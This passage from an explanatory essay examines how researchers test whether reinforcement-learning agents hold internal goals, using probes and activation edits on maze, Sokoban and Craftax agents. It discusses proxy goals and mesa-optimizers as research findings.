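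- It has a memory and can see that its commands are taking it away from the target, but it goes on giving the same commands.

None of these is proof, because the checks can be wrong. But the checks also limit how much of the failure a missed wall can explain. Suppose an agent with the goal misses 5% of walls of this kind and fails at 16% of those it sees. Its total failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16, or about 20%, the figure used in the detour example. The agent may have missed the wall this time, but the 18% probability that it has the goal already allows for that. If the agent also kept working for a worthless outcome, and the failure rates were the same as for the detour, that probability would drop to about 5%, as long as the two failures didn't have a common cause.

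An agent's behaviour may be better explained by a proxy goal or a reflex than by the proposed goal. Orseau and colleagues compare a system's description as a mechanism with its description as an agent, and the same comparison works informally across several tests. A reflex is the simpler explanation when one short rule predicts what the agent does in every test, while explaining its behaviour by the goal requires a new assumption each time. Suppose a mouse turns left at every blue tile. It does so after the cheese has moved, when there is a wall on the left, after the cheese has become harmful, and when the controls are reversed so that "left" takes it right. To explain this by a desire for cheese, we would have to assume that the mouse didn't see the cheese, missed the wall, hadn't learned about the harm and didn't notice which way it was going. If these assumptions were independent and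 each had a one in ten chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in 10,000.

If the mouse instead keeps finding its way to the cheese in new mazes, a goal explains its behavior more simply than a list of reflexes, which would need a new entry for almost every maze. *Discovering Agents* warns against comparing these explanations only on a system's ordinary behavior. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe looks designed to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Similarly, in the maze where the mouse trained, "turn left at blue tiles" and "get the cheese" may predict the same run.

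## Evidence from inside the agent

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, researchers can look inside the network for what produces it. They can record every activation in an artificial network and change any of them during a game, which is far harder to do in a rat's brain. They can also do this while the agent is failing, to check whether the mechanism that directed its behaviour before is still operating.

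### When an internal state is a goal

To show that a particular internal state is a represented goal, someone has to establish three things:

1. The state carries information about an outcome, such as reaching a certain square of a maze.
2. Changing the state redirects the agent towards whatever outcome the new state stands for.
3. This works in different situations and through different actions, so that the same change makes the agent turn left in one maze and right in another.

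The destination in a car's navigation system meets all three conditions. If the driver enters a new address, the directions change, wherever the car is and whichever roads are closed. The arrival time on the display also carries information about how the trip will end, but changing it wouldn't make the car arrive sooner. A thermostat's dial fails the third condition, because turning it only switches one heater on or off.

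### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers usually train a probe to find out what information a network holds, as Arghal and colleagues did to decode a language model's map. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a reading of $p\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ the list of weights. A high reading might mean "the agent will push this box up".

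An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, researchers edit the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match the edit.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did both. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers made the smallest edit that raises a probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$:

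$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha-p\cdot h)$$

For instance, if $h=(1,0)$ and $p=(1,2)$, the reading is 1. To raise it to 6, the formula adds $(1,2)$, which gives $h'=(2,2)$ and a reading of $2+4=6$.

The table shows how well each of four probes predicted the future and how often edits based on that probe changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score measures accuracy, penalising both false alarms and misses.

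| What the probe predicts | F1 score (out of 100) | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move off a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which way the agent will move off a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Editing the "next box" reading hardly affected what the agent did, so the network may not work by choosing a box and then deciding what to do with it, even though the F1 scores alone might suggest that it does.

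### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

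About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called *channels*, each 16 × 16 and laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

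In another experiment, researchers set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the activation corresponded to. The correct turns differ from maze to maze, so the edit can't have worked by triggering a fixed sequence of moves.

This control was only partial. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the agent at each square in turn, and calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct move along the direct route. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. An agent with a steady 0.695 chance of each correct move would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only

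$$0.695^{10}\approx 2.6\%$$

of the time, though it could still get there less directly. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer it to. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, which suggests that information about the cheese also reaches the agent's decisions in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

### A goal or a sighting

The channels that Mini and colleagues call a goal representation may only register where the cheese is. If so, altering them can redirect the agent without giving it a new goal, just as a flare can redirect a heat-seeking missile.

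Some of their other results support this objection. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved the same as when they hid the cheese. Adding the vector did not make it more likely to go for cheese it could already see. This would be surprising if the vector contained a desire for cheese, but it makes sense if the vector only carries the information that the cheese is there.

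The edited agent also sometimes ignored the place it was supposed to go, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores real cheese. In one example, the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the top right corner, and the agent went to the corner anyway. Similarly, a traveller may hear about a restaurant across town and decide not to go.

Outcome devaluation could help show whether the channels represent "there is cheese here" or "go here". A mouse that has eaten too much cheese can still see cheese it no longer wants. If the channels still marked the cheese after it had lost its value and the agent had stopped going to it, they would be tracking the cheese's location rather than a goal. The network's training gave it no reason to distinguish the two, because reaching the cheese always earned the same reward.

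So the channels probably hold a location, and whatever makes the agent go there is elsewhere in the network. The location could be part of a represented goal, but finding it doesn't show that the network contains the rest of the goal.

Mini and colleagues also looked for the proxy goal. They compared the network's activations in a maze with those in a copy whose open path extended further into the top right corner. Adding the difference to the network's activations drew the agent towards the corner, although subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. This is some evidence that the network represents the corner as a target, but the edit may only make the agent perceive an open path there.

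### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans instead of targets. Their Sokoban agent is model-free, but it has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

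These probes did far better than probes that received only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets over successive rounds of computation. The agent sometimes abandoned an obvious route that turned out to be impossible and formed a longer one.

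To test whether these plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type of level the agent walked the route, and in the other a box travelled along it. They rotated and reflected the levels to make 200 of each type. They then edited the agent's memory so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

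| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Random edit | Box takes the long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits made with random probes succeeded surprisingly often in some columns, and their success varied widely from probe to probe. A change in behaviour after an edit is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to random edits. Still, the trained probes did much better than the random ones in every layer.

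The agent still had to finish the level after these edits, and it got every box to a target by another route, so the edits did more than push it onto a different square. Taufeeque and colleagues saw something similar in their own Sokoban network. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead.

However, this shows only that the agent can reach the same outcome by different means, not that anyone can redirect it to a different outcome. No edit made it treat an ordinary square as a target. *Searching for Goals*, which reports a similar investigation in another game, describes this kind of redirection as infeasible in Sokoban.

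#### Time to think

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans they decoded became more accurate over those rounds. At about the stage of training when its plans became decodable, the agent also began to solve more levels when given extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network whose success rate rose by 4.7% when it had six extra thinking steps. Without the extra steps, it tended to push the first box onto a target too early on the levels that it needed them to solve.

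This network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. The circling seems to have given it time to plan, though an observer might take it as a sign that the network had no goal. When the researchers forced the network to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared. Its plans also improved faster while it was circling than at comparable moments when it wasn't.

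### A planner that fails on larger levels

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), provides a direct counterexample to the argument from failure. It found that the network's plans are visible in individual channels, without a probe. For example, a high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

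The network's learned connections extend these plans one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it, so another route can take over. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers erased the information in the 59 channels that hold plans, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

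Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, on simple but long zig-zag levels. It solved them up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, no matter how much thinking time it had. It solved another level, which required it to back out of a dead end while planning, at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

The later study shows why. The activations fade as a plan gets longer, and on a large level the plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each extension keeps 85% of the signal. After five squares, 44% is left, but after twenty squares only

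$$0.85^{20}\approx 4\%.$$

Multiplying the connections by 1.2 would raise the 0.85 to 1.02, so the signal would no longer fade, but a factor of 1.4 would raise it to 1.19, and the signal would grow out of control. The real network is more complicated, but it behaved similarly. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the connections that maintain its memory by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and versions of the dead-end level up to 40 × 40. A factor of 1.4 could trap the plan in a loop, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 1.4 as the factor that worked on a 40 × 40 level.

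The network's final stage accepts only 10 × 10 boards. To run the network on larger ones, the researchers replaced that stage with a small probe, which matched the original's move 77.9% of the time. Some failures on large levels may come from this replacement. But it can't fully explain the zig-zag failures, because strengthening the memory connections was enough to fix them on levels up to 25 × 25.

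The repair multiplied existing connection weights by a single number, with no training and no new reward, so it's hard to see how it could have given the network a goal it previously lacked. If working back from the target squares to find routes for the boxes counts as having the goal of getting them there, the network had that goal when it failed. The failure alone doesn't show that the network lacked the goal.

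The network also pursues something different from its reward. Training penalised every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of route length in its plans. It normally takes the shorter route because that route connects first. When they started it with two routes already drawn to within two squares of the target, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one.

They conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. This seems reasonable for its planning within a level, though they can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

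### Reflexes for particular goals

*Searching for Goals* had much less success with an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with about five million weights. Linear probes trained to predict possible subgoals, such as the next item the agent would gather, were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations. Edits based on the probes did not make the agent pursue other goals.

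A second approach worked better. Copies of the agent were trained further with a new reward, for example only for killing cows or only for making torches. Transplanting the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most into the original agent was enough to make it do as well as the retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once usually made it pursue both.

These weights might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might just strengthen reflexes, such as hitting any cow that comes close. *Searching for Goals* favours the second interpretation. It concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no long-range reasoning that anyone could aim at a new goal. The further training also rewarded the agent for the new behaviour, so the transplants don't show that it was pursuing cows or torches before that training.

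In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents that searched for food in a simulated world with predators and food patches that ran out. Like the Sokoban agents, these agents had no explicit model of their environment. The researchers analysed the agents' behaviour together with their internal activity, and found structured behaviour that resembled planning. This is weaker evidence than a plan that someone has located and edited, but it suggests that what the Sokoban networks learned may not be peculiar to box-pushing puzzles.

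### When a search finds nothing

*Searching for Goals* infers from its probes that the Craftax agent doesn't represent explicit goals, but the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If the observation already makes the next step obvious, a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the agent represents a goal. The failed edits are better evidence, but they could have failed because the probes picked out the wrong directions in the network.

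Studies of a Sokoban-playing network show that researchers can miss planning mechanisms an agent has. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. A year later, they found both in the same network. Edits based on their probe for the agent's own movements had worked at most 20.7% of the time, even when any alternative direction counted as a success. Direct edits to the channels for those movements worked 53.2% of the time. The probe had given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the relevant ones.

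A goal may also take a form that nobody thought to look for. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the work of Mini and colleagues to mazes with several targets. It finds that strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become more positive as the agent collects what is there. The agent has no specialised channel for each target, so someone looking only for such channels would have missed this pattern.

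How much a failed search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose we start with even odds that a network has a represented goal, and the search never finds one that isn't there. If it would find a real one only 20% of the time, the probability after a failed search is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times1}\approx0.44.$$

If it would find a real one 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.09.

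Researchers could estimate that success rate by trying the method on networks known to have a goal. For example, they could build a Craftax agent with an explicit variable for its current target, train a network to imitate it across many targets, and check that the network switches targets when instructed. They could then measure how often their probes and edits find the target inside the network. If the method usually succeeds there but repeatedly finds nothing in an ordinary Craftax agent of similar size, that would be real evidence that the ordinary agent has no such goal.
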